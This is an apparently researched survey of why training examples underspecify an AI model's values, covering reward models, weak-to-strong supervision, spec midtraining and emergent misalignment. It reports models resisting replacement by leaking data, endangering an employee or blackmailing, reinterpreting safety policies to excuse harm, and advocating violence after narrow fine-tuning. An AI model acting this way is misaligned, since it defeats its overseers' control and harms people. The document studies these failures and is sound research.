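D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found similar differences in image recognition, medicine and language processing. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. These models can still behave very differently on other data.

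They distinguish this from cases in which another rule scores better on the test than the intended one. One network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious ones. The surgeons may have known things the photographs didn't show, so a network that used the marks would score higher than one that looked only at the skin. We would expect every random seed to produce this fault. When a procedure is merely underspecified, the intended rule scores as well as the others, but nothing ensures that training will find it.

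Learned values can go wrong whether or not raters make mistakes. A rule that values whatever raters approve of fits the ratings as well as the intended function when raters make no mistakes, and better when they do.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier with different random seeds. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict its accuracy on altered ones. Copies of a larger classifier, first trained on 300 million other images, also differed more on altered images. They averaged 86.2 percent on the ordinary test, and changing the contrast of the images raised the standard deviation from about 0.1 to 1.9 points.

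The researchers also trained ten copies of a network that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, leaving photographs from one type of camera out of the training data. The copies' accuracy varied more on photographs from that camera type than on the standard test. Two copies whose predicted probabilities were about equally reliable on the four familiar camera types differed markedly in reliability on the new one. A similar test on skin photographs gave less clear results. Accuracy seemed unusually variable for two skin types, but chance could easily explain the variation for one of them, and the researchers called all their results across skin types exploratory.

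McCoy and colleagues had guessed that their copies of BERT would vary even more if the pretraining on general text also varied. D'Amour and colleagues repeated the sentence experiment with several pretrained versions of BERT and found that the pretraining seed affected the results too.

### Reward models with different seeds

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, ran the same kind of experiment on reward models. They pretrained a language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the seed. For each task, they then trained each pretrained model five times to score outputs, producing 25 reward models of each size. One task was to predict which of two summaries of a Reddit post people would prefer. The largest models were right 71.4 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

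To test the reward models in use, the researchers had a language model write 16 summaries of each post and used each reward model to pick the best. Two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different summaries more than half the time. Near-ties could account for some of this, since there were 16 summaries to choose from. But reward models from other pretraining runs also scored a model's top choices significantly lower than that model did. The gap was smaller between reward models from the same run.

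The researchers then trained language models to produce summaries that one reward model scored highly. The different reward models' scores for these summaries agreed less and less, especially when the penalty for drifting from the starting model was weak. Cross and colleagues described this danger, that optimization leads to the outputs on which reward models differ.

These experiments only roughly represent rival value functions, because the reward models got more than a quarter of the preferences wrong. Different models could have learned different mistakes about ordinary summaries, and training against the models would then have magnified those mistakes. But such mistakes can't fully explain the CoinRun result, since going right and getting the coin earned exactly the same reward.

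### Supervisors that know less than the model

In all of these experiments the training labels came from people or programs that could judge the cases they labeled. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied what happens when the supervisor is less capable than the system it trains. They used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a much larger one as the student. The experiment has three steps:

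1. Train the small model on correct answers, then have it label new examples. It makes mistakes, and its accuracy is the weak performance.
2. Train the large model on those labels, mistakes included. Its accuracy is the weak-to-strong performance.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling.

The main measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

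PGR = (weak-to-strong performance − weak performance) / (strong ceiling − weak performance).

Suppose the small supervisor model judges 60 percent of programs correctly, the student that learned from it judges 70 percent correctly, and the copy that learned from correct answers judges 85 percent correctly. The gap between the supervisor and the copy is 25 points, and the student has recovered 10 of them, so the PGR is 10/25, or 40 percent. A student that only copied its supervisor would have a PGR of 0. The PGR doesn't show which mistakes remain. This student could have corrected the supervisor's careless mistakes and still approve every program whose security hole the supervisor couldn't see.

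Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest student was pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest supervisor. The table gives their results.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | often above 50% for the largest students | rewarding confidence raised it from about 25% to nearly 80% with the weakest supervisor and the largest student |
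| Chess puzzles | from near 0 with the weakest supervisors to above 40% when the gap was small | a chain of intermediate models, each labeling examples for the next |
| Predicting human preferences between chatbot replies | about 10%, almost never above 20% | further training on the replies themselves, without the preferences, added 10 to 20 points |

The method in the first row rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when those answers contradict the labels. Because students almost always did better than their supervisors, they must have relied partly on what they had learned in pretraining. But the last row, which is the closest to learned values, has the weakest result. With a PGR of 10 percent, the student in the earlier example would judge only 62.5 percent of programs correctly.

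Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, a student trained simply to fit the labels should copy its supervisor perfectly, errors included, and have a PGR of 0. Their students picked up some of the supervisors' errors. When the gap in ability between student and supervisor was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell, even before it had seen every example once. Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer of the errors than smaller ones.

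PGR rose with the size of the student on the language tasks but fell on the chess puzzles. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that it also fell steadily in image recognition as the supervisor became weaker. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives mathematical limits on the student's errors and concludes that the supervisor has to be fairly accurate and well calibrated, and that the student should not train too long on the supervisor's labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) still describes the three steps and PGR as the standard design.

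The 2025 theory also includes a result that might apply to uncheckable cases. When the answer is a number or a distribution rather than a category, the student provably improves on its supervisor, under certain assumptions, by at least as much as the two disagree. Developers can measure this disagreement without knowing any correct answers, but they would still need a reason to believe that the assumptions hold for cases nobody can check.

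### Easy examples and hard tests

In a different experiment, all the labels are correct but cover only easy cases. This is closer to the bank's situation, where reviewers judge short programs correctly and can't judge long ones. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), Peter Hase and colleagues gave the language model Llama 2 either easy or hard examples and then tested it on hard questions.

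The largest version of Llama 2 did about as well on hard questions after easy examples as after hard ones. On two sets of exam questions, easy and hard examples in the prompt worked equally well. On a set of school mathematics problems, easy examples seemed to prepare the model less well than hard ones for the hard problems, but equally well for the full range. The paper attributes these results to knowledge the model had already learned in pretraining, which a few examples were enough to bring out.

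This is encouraging, because a reward model could likewise have learned what makes software secure before it saw the bank's ratings. But people could answer the hard questions, so a model that had learned to predict what a knowledgeable person would write would score as well as one that had learned to give the true answer.

### Disagreement as a warning

If several models fit the checked cases but give different verdicts on another case, the checked cases don't determine the verdict on that case. Developers can see that the verdicts differ without knowing which is correct, so they can also look for differences on cases they can't check.

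Training several models may not reveal much, since they may all learn the same rule. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, therefore train one network with two or more heads, each of which gives its own answer. In their running example, every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, so a classifier could label them all correctly using either the animal or the background. Training pushes every head to label these photographs correctly and also pushes the heads' answers apart on a second, unlabelled set, such as photographs of cows in the desert.

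Training makes the heads' answers as close to statistically independent as possible, so that knowing one head's answer doesn't help predict another's. In the example, one head might then learn to recognize the animal and another the background. Rewarding the heads only for giving opposite answers wouldn't be enough, because one head could reverse every answer of another while relying on the same features of the image.

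A person chooses between the heads by labeling the photographs on which they disagree most, and one photograph of a cow in the desert could be enough. In a test with water birds that always appeared on water and land birds that always appeared on land, Lee and colleagues measured accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background. Their method reached 82.4 percent, while two separately trained networks reached 34.8 percent. Using extra labels to pick the better network raised this only to 36.0 percent, because neither network had learned to rely on the bird.

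The bank could use this method to find out that its record is compatible with both verdicts on Encryption, and then delay adopting it. It couldn't complete the second step, because no reviewer can supply the label that would decide between the heads. Lee and colleagues also suggest choosing by looking at which part of the image each head relies on. A person who saw that one head relied on the bird and another on the water would know which to keep without new labels. Developers might similarly be able to distinguish a head that tracks security holes from one that tracks what reviewers notice, if they could interpret a network's internal activity well enough.

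Unlabeled examples can also help a system without a person having to choose. The 2023 CoinRun study trained another agent with the coin always at the right, then let it keep learning on levels where the coin was elsewhere. The agent got no reward information on those levels, yet it learned to go for the coin. Levels without rewards are compatible with both going right and going for the coin, so the preference for the coin must have come from the design of the learning procedure.

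### Why agreement proves little

Agreement would be strong evidence if models made their mistakes independently. Suppose each of five models wrongly approves 10 percent of unsound programs. If their mistakes are independent, all five will approve the same unsound program one time in 100,000. If they all overlook the same kind of flaw, all five might approve the same unsound program 10 percent of the time.

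Real models share many of their mistakes. On the ordinary test, all 100 copies of BERT were wrong on 526 of 9,815 examples. If each copy had a 16 percent chance of being wrong on any example, independently of the others, the chance that all 100 would be wrong on a given one would be about 10^−80. Some of the 526 probably have incorrect labels, but others require counting or knowledge of the world that BERT lacked. On sentences like the one about the student and the doctor, the best copy scored only 4 percent, so a developer looking for disagreement between copies there would have found almost none.

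Eisenstein and colleagues observed the same thing when they combined reward models. With a single reward model, the resulting summaries beat the starting model's 85.3 percent of the time, as scored by a larger reward model. Averaging five reward models that shared a pretraining run raised this to 87.3 percent, and averaging five from different pretraining runs raised it to 90 percent. But the combined models still rewarded some bad habits. When the researchers trained an assistant to be helpful, about half of its answers turned into lists, although only about 8 percent of the answers that people had preferred were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. Models trained to summarize accurately wrote short summaries that left out numbers. In each case, all the reward models in the group rewarded the change.

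Their explanation is that training moves the system far from the examples people rated, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same mistaken way. They detected more of this exploitation when the judge was a language model that had not been trained on the human ratings than when it was the larger reward model, which had been trained on them.

*UMM-RM* (2025) reviews methods that reduce the computation needed to use groups of reward models, such as giving one network several heads or averaging the parameters of several models. It also cites work on the importance of diverse reward signals. Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest a drawback to these methods, because models that share most of a network are likely to share its mistakes.

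### What a withheld answer can establish

In each of these experiments, someone could check the withheld answers. The experimenters could see the coin, any reader of English can tell that the lawyer need not have visited the doctor, and Burns and colleagues had correct answers to grade their students against. Expecting models to treat uncheckable cases in the same way is a further induction, and all the evidence for it comes from checkable cases, just as all the emeralds in Goodman's example were examined before t.

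Burns and colleagues give two reasons to think this difference matters. Their students had not specifically learned to imitate small language models, but future systems will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, so they may learn the human simulator more easily. The students had also probably read human answers to similar questions during pretraining. Knowledge that no human has won't appear in any training text, and it may be harder to draw out. In a partial test of this second worry, a weak image classifier supervised a model pretrained on images without labels, and the student still did much better than its supervisor.

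The failure in CoinRun is enough to refute the claim that correct rewards always teach the intended goal, but a success rules out only the rival rules that would have failed the same test. Suppose a developer considers the intended rule, the novice rule and the expert rule equally likely, and a system trained on novices' correct judgments then passes the test described earlier, on cases that only experts can check. This result excludes the novice rule and raises the probability of each of the other two from 1/3 to 1/2. Any number of further tests of this kind would leave those two equally likely.

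The developer may have other reasons to distinguish them. The labels came from novices, so nothing in the labels suggests a rule that stops at the limit of what experts know. For a system that had seen only programs and labels, the expert rule would be nearly as arbitrary as the date in Goodman's riddle. But a language model has been trained on a great deal of expert writing, and may readily learn to predict experts' opinions.

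Tests with withheld answers should raise confidence most when the withheld cases are hard for the supervisor in the same way that uncheckable cases are hard for everyone. For example, a hidden flaw that only a specialist can find is a better test than a blurred photograph. The evidence is stronger if the result also holds for models with different pretraining, and if it doesn't weaken as the gap between supervisor and student grows. So far, results for factual language tasks come closer to meeting these conditions than those for human preferences, where students recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

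## How earlier training changes what the same examples teach

A language model's inductive bias includes what it learned, for example from expert writing, before fine-tuning (further training on examples of the behavior developers want). In 2026 several research groups changed this earlier learning and measured what models then learned from the fine-tuning examples. They found that the same examples can teach different values, but their results conflict on how long the effect lasts.

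### One set of cheese preferences, two values

Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic write a model spec or constitution, a document that describes how their models should behave. They then usually fine-tune a model on conversations in which an assistant behaves as the document requires. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, argue that this can fail because the conversations don't determine how the model should behave in other situations. They add a stage called midtraining between pretraining on general text and fine-tuning. In this stage the model learns from varied synthetic documents about the spec and the reasons behind it.

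Their simplest experiment uses preferences about cheese. Suppose a model learns from conversations in which an assistant prefers cream cheese to Brie and makes similar choices. The assistant may favor affordable, easy-to-get things, or things associated with American culture, or it may just like certain cheeses. All three rules fit the conversations. But if the assistant had to choose between a cheap imported bicycle and an expensive one made in Ohio, the first rule would lead it to choose the imported one, the second would lead it to choose the one from Ohio, and the third wouldn't apply.

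Li and colleagues wrote two specs with the same cheese preferences but different reasons for them, affordability in one and pro-America values in the other. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a fairly small language model from Meta, each on documents about one spec, then fine-tuned both on the same cheese conversations. The affordability copy then preferred cheaper items in art, transportation and fashion, none of which came up in the cheese conversations. The pro-America copy endorsed more pro-America positions on economic and cultural questions.

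To test whether the documents alone had taught these values, Li and colleagues fine-tuned other midtrained copies on general instructions without any cheese preferences. These copies extended the values to new cases less well than the copies trained on both the documents and the cheese conversations. The conversations therefore contributed to the result, and what they taught depended on the documents.

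Midtraining may work a little like changing the language in which a learner measures simplicity. In the earlier example, the choice of language decided whether the intended value function or the approval rule was simpler. Similarly, a model trained on text about affordability may already have a single concept that explains all the cheese preferences. This is only an analogy, since nobody has measured how long a description of either value would be in Llama.

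Both specs worked, so the method would presumably work just as well for a value the developers didn't want. The experiment therefore doesn't show that models favor the values people intend.

### From cheese to company email

Li and colleagues also tested midtraining on a more serious problem. In their test, a model handles a company's email and learns from the messages that the company may replace it. It can try to prevent this by, for example, leaking confidential information or endangering an employee. Researchers call such behavior agentic misalignment because the model acts through tools instead of only answering questions.

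The spec for this test contains reasons for a model to accept being replaced. One is that fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and another is that a model with limited knowledge has reason to doubt that the end justifies the means. The spec also draws on Buddhist writing about impermanence. The fine-tuning conversations were much simpler than the test, each with one question, one answer and no tools. For comparison, Li and colleagues used an existing method called deliberative alignment, in which they fine-tuned models on conversations that included the assistant's written reasoning but gave them no documents. The table shows how often the models took harmful actions.

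| Model | Before training | Conversations with written reasoning | Documents, then conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The documents made a large difference for Qwen2.5. For Qwen3, the comparison method removed most of the harmful behavior, and adding the documents halved what was left. On both models, training on the documents and then on conversations without written reasoning also worked better than training only on conversations with reasoning.

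Li and colleagues then varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents at 41 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Adding the documents improved the results for every number of examples. Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer examples to do as well as it did without the documents. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer if the examples had no written reasoning and 10 times fewer if they did.

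With the largest number of examples, however, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents as with them, provided the examples included reasoning. Both versions rarely misbehaved, so a harder test might still show a difference. The documents may also become unnecessary with enough of these examples, because the model can learn the reasons from the examples. Li and colleagues trained only one copy at each size, so small differences in these results mean little.

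### Rules, reasons and more rules

Developers disagree about whether a spec should rely on explicit rules or on explanations that help a model use its judgment. Explanations might help in situations that no rule covers. But more detailed rules would cover more situations, and general values might be too vague for a model to follow.

Li and colleagues compared three specs with the same five core rules. The first had only the rules, the second added the reasons for each rule, and the third divided each rule into many subrules. The second and third were equally long, and all three produced the same amount of training data. Adding either reasons or subrules reduced harmful behavior.

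The models justified their actions differently. A model trained on the bare rules sometimes reinterpreted its own safety policies to excuse a harmful action. Li and colleagues call this policy misuse.

| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5 | Policy misuse, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules and reasons | 2% | 0% |

Policy misuse is a real example of a model reading a text in a way its writers didn't intend. Giving reasons made such readings less common than adding the same amount of detail did.

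Including reasons in the fine-tuning examples also seems to help. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 conversations in which an assistant could pursue its goal by unethical means, keeping only those in which it didn't. The rate of harmful behavior fell only from 22 to 15 percent, even though these situations closely resembled the test. The researchers then generated new responses with extra instructions that made the assistant more likely to discuss its ethics and values, and removed the instructions before training. Training on these responses reduced the rate to about 3 percent.

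The assistant avoided the unethical option in both sets of conversations, so a record of its decisions alone would look the same for both. Yet training on one set made the model behave differently from training on the other.

Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as about 85 million tokens of test-like situations, even though the conversations were much less like the test. The resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of misaligned behavior. The result suggests that similarity to the test matters less than one might expect, at least when the responses are thoughtful. The benefit depended heavily on how well the responses were written. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution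 better, the rate of harmful behavior rose from about 1 percent to 19 percent.

### Where the effect faded

In March 2026, two months before Li and colleagues published their results, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported less encouraging results. The experiment used a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which AI systems choose the aligned action in fictional situations. They trained a second copy on the same number of documents in which the systems choose the misaligned action, and a baseline copy on neither set. The documents included news articles, textbook chapters, science fiction and movie plots.

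All three copies then went through reasoning training on mathematics, coding and question answering. The researchers left out safety training so that it wouldn't hide the effect of the documents.

On multiple-choice questions about similar fictional situations, the copy with aligned documents did best and the copy with misaligned documents did worst, as expected. The difference was smaller on questions from an AI safety textbook, which resembled the documents less. On seven tests of ordinary chat, the two midtrained copies scored about the same, except that the copy with aligned documents did better on a blackmail scenario and the copy with misaligned documents did better on questions that required concern for people's long-term well-being. The three copies' average scores did not differ significantly on tests in which they acted as agents.

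Both midtrained copies did at least as well as the baseline on every chat test. OpenAI suggests that documents about misalignment may make the subject more salient to a model, whichever choice the AI in the story makes. If so, the copies learned from the subject the stories shared rather than from whether the AI in them chose well or badly.

Several differences between the experiments could explain why Li and colleagues got a stronger result.

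| | Li and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Discussions of a spec and its reasons | Fictional situations in which an AI makes a good or bad choice |
| Amount | 41 million tokens in the test of scale | About 340 million tokens |
| Training afterwards | Conversations that follow the spec | Mathematics, coding and question answering, without safety training |
| Main tests | Harmful actions by an agent facing replacement | Many kinds of misbehavior in chat and by agents |

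The most important difference is probably the training that followed the documents. OpenAI's copies never saw examples of the behavior the documents were supposed to encourage. They resemble the models that Li and colleagues trained on documents alone, which also did far worse than those trained on both documents and examples, so the two results are compatible. OpenAI's researchers also say that 340 million tokens may have been too few, and they list documents about a model's spec among the alternatives worth trying.

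OpenAI's result is harder to reconcile with another finding by Kutasov and colleagues. They trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, and its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent without any change to the later fine-tuning. They also report that improvements of this kind lasted through reinforcement learning. The two groups partly agree about blackmail, since it was one of the few tests on which OpenAI's aligned stories helped. But they used different models and documents, and neither tried the other's, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

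A smaller experiment also found that the effect can fade. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents in which concern for animals goes together with good results. The model scored 77 percent on a test of compassionate reasoning about animals, while a copy trained on questions and answers scored 40 percent. This comparison favors the documents, because they supplied about 5.1 million relevant tokens and the questions and answers only about 0.2 million. After further training on 5,000 unrelated examples, the advantage was gone.

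For learned values, this means a bias can be strong when fine-tuning begins and still have little effect on the finished model. Unrelated training can weaken it without any examples that contradict it.

### The same method on Gemini

Later in 2026, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind adapted Li and colleagues' method to Gemini 3 Flash, one of the company's commercial models. The team wrote a list of good traits, produced documents about a Gemini that has them, and then fine-tuned the model on conversations in which an assistant displays those traits. Each conversation consisted of a request for difficult advice and one reply.

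The team tested the model in four unfamiliar kinds of situation. In one, it acted as a therapist for a client with worsening delusions. Another gave it strong incentives to meet a target by breaking rules, and another threatened its autonomy. In the last, a second model had five turns to provoke it into violating one of the traits. Fine-tuning on the conversations helped in all four. Midtraining helped in most and often added to the benefit of fine-tuning, but the team spent many weeks on it before getting good results, and early attempts often severely damaged the model's other abilities.

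When asked which values were important, the early midtrained models also gave answers that matched the list of traits, but they often didn't show those traits in conversations. A model can therefore learn from documents which values its developers want and still not act on them.

Examples can also teach a broader rule than intended. To encourage the model to take the right amount of initiative, the team wrote conversations in which the assistant asks for clarification when a request is unclear. The model learned to always ask for clarification, even when someone asked "What is 1+1?" Each conversation was reasonable by itself, but together they fit both "ask when the request is unclear" and "always ask". The agents in CoinRun faced the same ambiguity, since the coin was always at the right-hand end.

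The team then built a tool that searches a whole dataset for patterns that come up too often. One such pattern was replies that began by affirming the user's feelings. After the team removed those conversations and retrained the model, it began 20 percent of its replies this way, down from 26 percent, but it confirmed clients' delusions about as often as before. So training can give a model habits that don't affect its score on the test its developers are watching.

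### How far developers can predict the effects

If developers could predict how training a model on one value would affect its other values, they could correct some mistakes before training. In the study described earlier, Liu and colleagues found that written descriptions of values hardly predicted these effects, while a model's internal activity predicted them with a rank correlation of 0.45. That correlation accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the rankings.

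The researchers trained the models in two ways. One used 5,000 synthetic prompts with suitable responses for each of the 66 values. The other used 4,000 pairs of preferred and rejected responses for each value, but covered only 49 values, because public datasets contained too few relevant preferences for the rest. To keep the two comparable, they tested their predictions only on models trained on those 49. Comparing examples of responses that followed or violated each value predicted the effects somewhat better than comparing descriptions, but not as well as comparing internal activity.

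Values that were close together in one model's internal map were usually close together in the other models' maps too, with an average rank correlation of 0.84 between models. This suggests that the models share an inductive bias over values, probably because they learned from much the same human writing. The shared bias makes predictions easier to transfer from one model to another, but it also means that several models could extend a value in the same mistaken way, so agreement between them would again be weak evidence.

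How values relate to each other may also affect how firmly a model keeps to them. Liu and colleagues trained 64 models on different sets of six values. They then inserted words that went against those values into each model's reply and checked whether the model returned to its values. Models did so more often when the six values were close together in internal activity, with a correlation of 0.43. Similarity between the values' written descriptions had no significant relationship with how often models returned to them. However, a set of bad values could be just as coherent as a set of good ones.

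### Whether models favor broad extensions

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can change behavior far beyond it. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure computer code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money and advocating wiping out humanity (recounted in Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*). Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*) found it under many other conditions, including when they trained reasoning models by reinforcement learning. *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors* presents it as one case of a general tendency for models to extend new behavior far beyond narrow training data, often in ways that are hard to predict from the data.

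The insecure code fits at least two rules: a narrow one, to write insecure code and otherwise behave as before, and a broad one, to do harm whatever the subject. If models usually learn something like the broad rule, they may have an inductive bias toward broad rules.

Soligo and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence for such a bias in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. They got a model to learn the narrow behavior, but they had to add a training penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The broad solution had a lower loss and held up better when the researchers disturbed it slightly. It also had more influence on how the model handled text like that in its pretraining data, which suggests that earlier training contributes to the bias. However, the lower loss means that the broad solution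 also fit the training data better, so part of its advantage came from the data.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also looked for narrow solutions. They trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice and varied how the size of the training steps changed over time. They found no meaningful example of a version that learned the advice equally well but behaved better on other subjects. They tried only one model and one set of advice, and other training methods might still find such a version.

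The model's state before fine-tuning partly predicted which questions would later get harmful answers. Its internal activity on each question explained 20 to 50 percent of the variation in the scores its answers received after fine-tuning. But earlier training couldn't be the whole explanation, because the same model misbehaved on different questions after fine-tuning on different data.

How far a behavior spreads also seems to depend on the persona, or consistent character, that a model adopts while learning it. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) studied four behaviors in two models and found that a behavior spread less the further the training context was from the default persona, the model's usual helpful assistant character. The paper presents this distance as a way to predict which of several contexts will lead to narrower generalization, but not how far a behavior will spread.

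Kutasov and colleagues saw a related effect in Claude Sonnet 4. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, it behaved much worse when the scenario's AI had a name other than Claude. Its good behavior seems to have been partly tied to the Claude character, so even good values that generalize broadly may not carry over when the model takes on a different role.

### How solid the evidence for broad extensions is

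Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found that the details were fragile. They trained a Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, as few as 40 safe examples seemed to repair its behavior, and it stayed well behaved even after more training on risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, further training on risky advice made the model misaligned again.

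The length of the answers had therefore produced much of the apparently lasting return to good values. Rao and colleagues conclude that both the misalignment and its repair may be superficial. Their main measurement used only eight questions and one model, too few to dismiss emergent misalignment in general. But it shows that a feature nobody thought of as a value can affect what a model seems to have learned about values.

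Domingues and colleagues point out that reported rates also depend on the questions, the model that grades the answers and the score at which an answer counts as misaligned. They tested eight models after fine-tuning on 13 datasets, using 3,202 test items that covered eight kinds of behavior, such as deception and discrimination. They excluded items from the same subject area as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. The control models showed almost no increase in misaligned behavior, so neither the prompts nor fine-tuning in general can explain most of the effect.

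Domingues and colleagues found that models with the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. "Do harm whatever the subject" is therefore too simple a description of what these models learned, and several broad rules may be involved. They consider it an open question why the effects of narrow training spread so widely. They trained each model only once on each dataset, so it is hard to tell how much the profiles would change with a different random seed.

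Forgetting may also be part of the explanation. Zhang and colleagues note that fine-tuning can overwrite what a model learned in safety training. In their experiments, fine-tuning on even the highest-voted answers to chemistry questions from a public website caused some broad misalignment, although the lowest-voted answers caused more. If good answers can have this effect, some of the change may come from losing old behavior rather than extending new behavior.

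There is reasonable evidence that models often extend what they learn more broadly than the examples require. This bias would make a model less likely to learn a value function that differs from the intended one only in a narrow class of cases, such as payment systems submitted after a certain date. It would do much less to favor "what is good" over "what a human rater would approve", because both rules apply to every case. If a model has started to learn the approval rule, the bias could even lead the model to apply that rule more widely.

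### What stated reasons leave open

Since giving reasons helped in several of these experiments, the bank might try to exclude the approval rule by stating the intended one. It could write "Approve only programs that are safe for customers" in the documents it gives its system. But "safe" could mean that a program has no security holes, or that it has none a reviewer would object to. The bank could add that holes matter because thieves can use them even if no reviewer has noticed them. This would help because it contradicts the second reading. But any explanation is finite, and its words also have to be applied to new cases, so Kripke's skeptic could give those words unusual meanings too.

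Some readings of the examples may be more likely than others, because a language model has already learned how people normally use words. Li and colleagues also found that policy misuse became much rarer when they added reasons. But a model that learns from a document about what its developers want can adopt the values in it, or it can learn to predict which answers the developers would accept. Both lead to the same behavior as long as the developers can recognize a bad answer.

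Every success in these experiments also came from cases that a person or a grading model could score, such as whether leaking company information was harmful, whether one item was cheaper than another, or whether a therapist had confirmed a delusion. A good score can still be misleading. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on situations close to their test, its harmful behavior decreased in the test, but its behavior did not improve in a separate set of audits.

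The need for scoring also affects which values researchers can study. Liu and colleagues started with 211 principles from Claude's constitution. They used a language model to remove those that were poorly defined, those that a grader couldn't recognize in a single exchange, and those whose opposite a model would refuse to produce. They then cut the remaining 106 to 66 by removing duplicates and a few other unsuitable principles. They had trouble studying the principle that a model should not pose an existential threat to humanity, because the method requires examples of the opposite behavior and models refused to write them.
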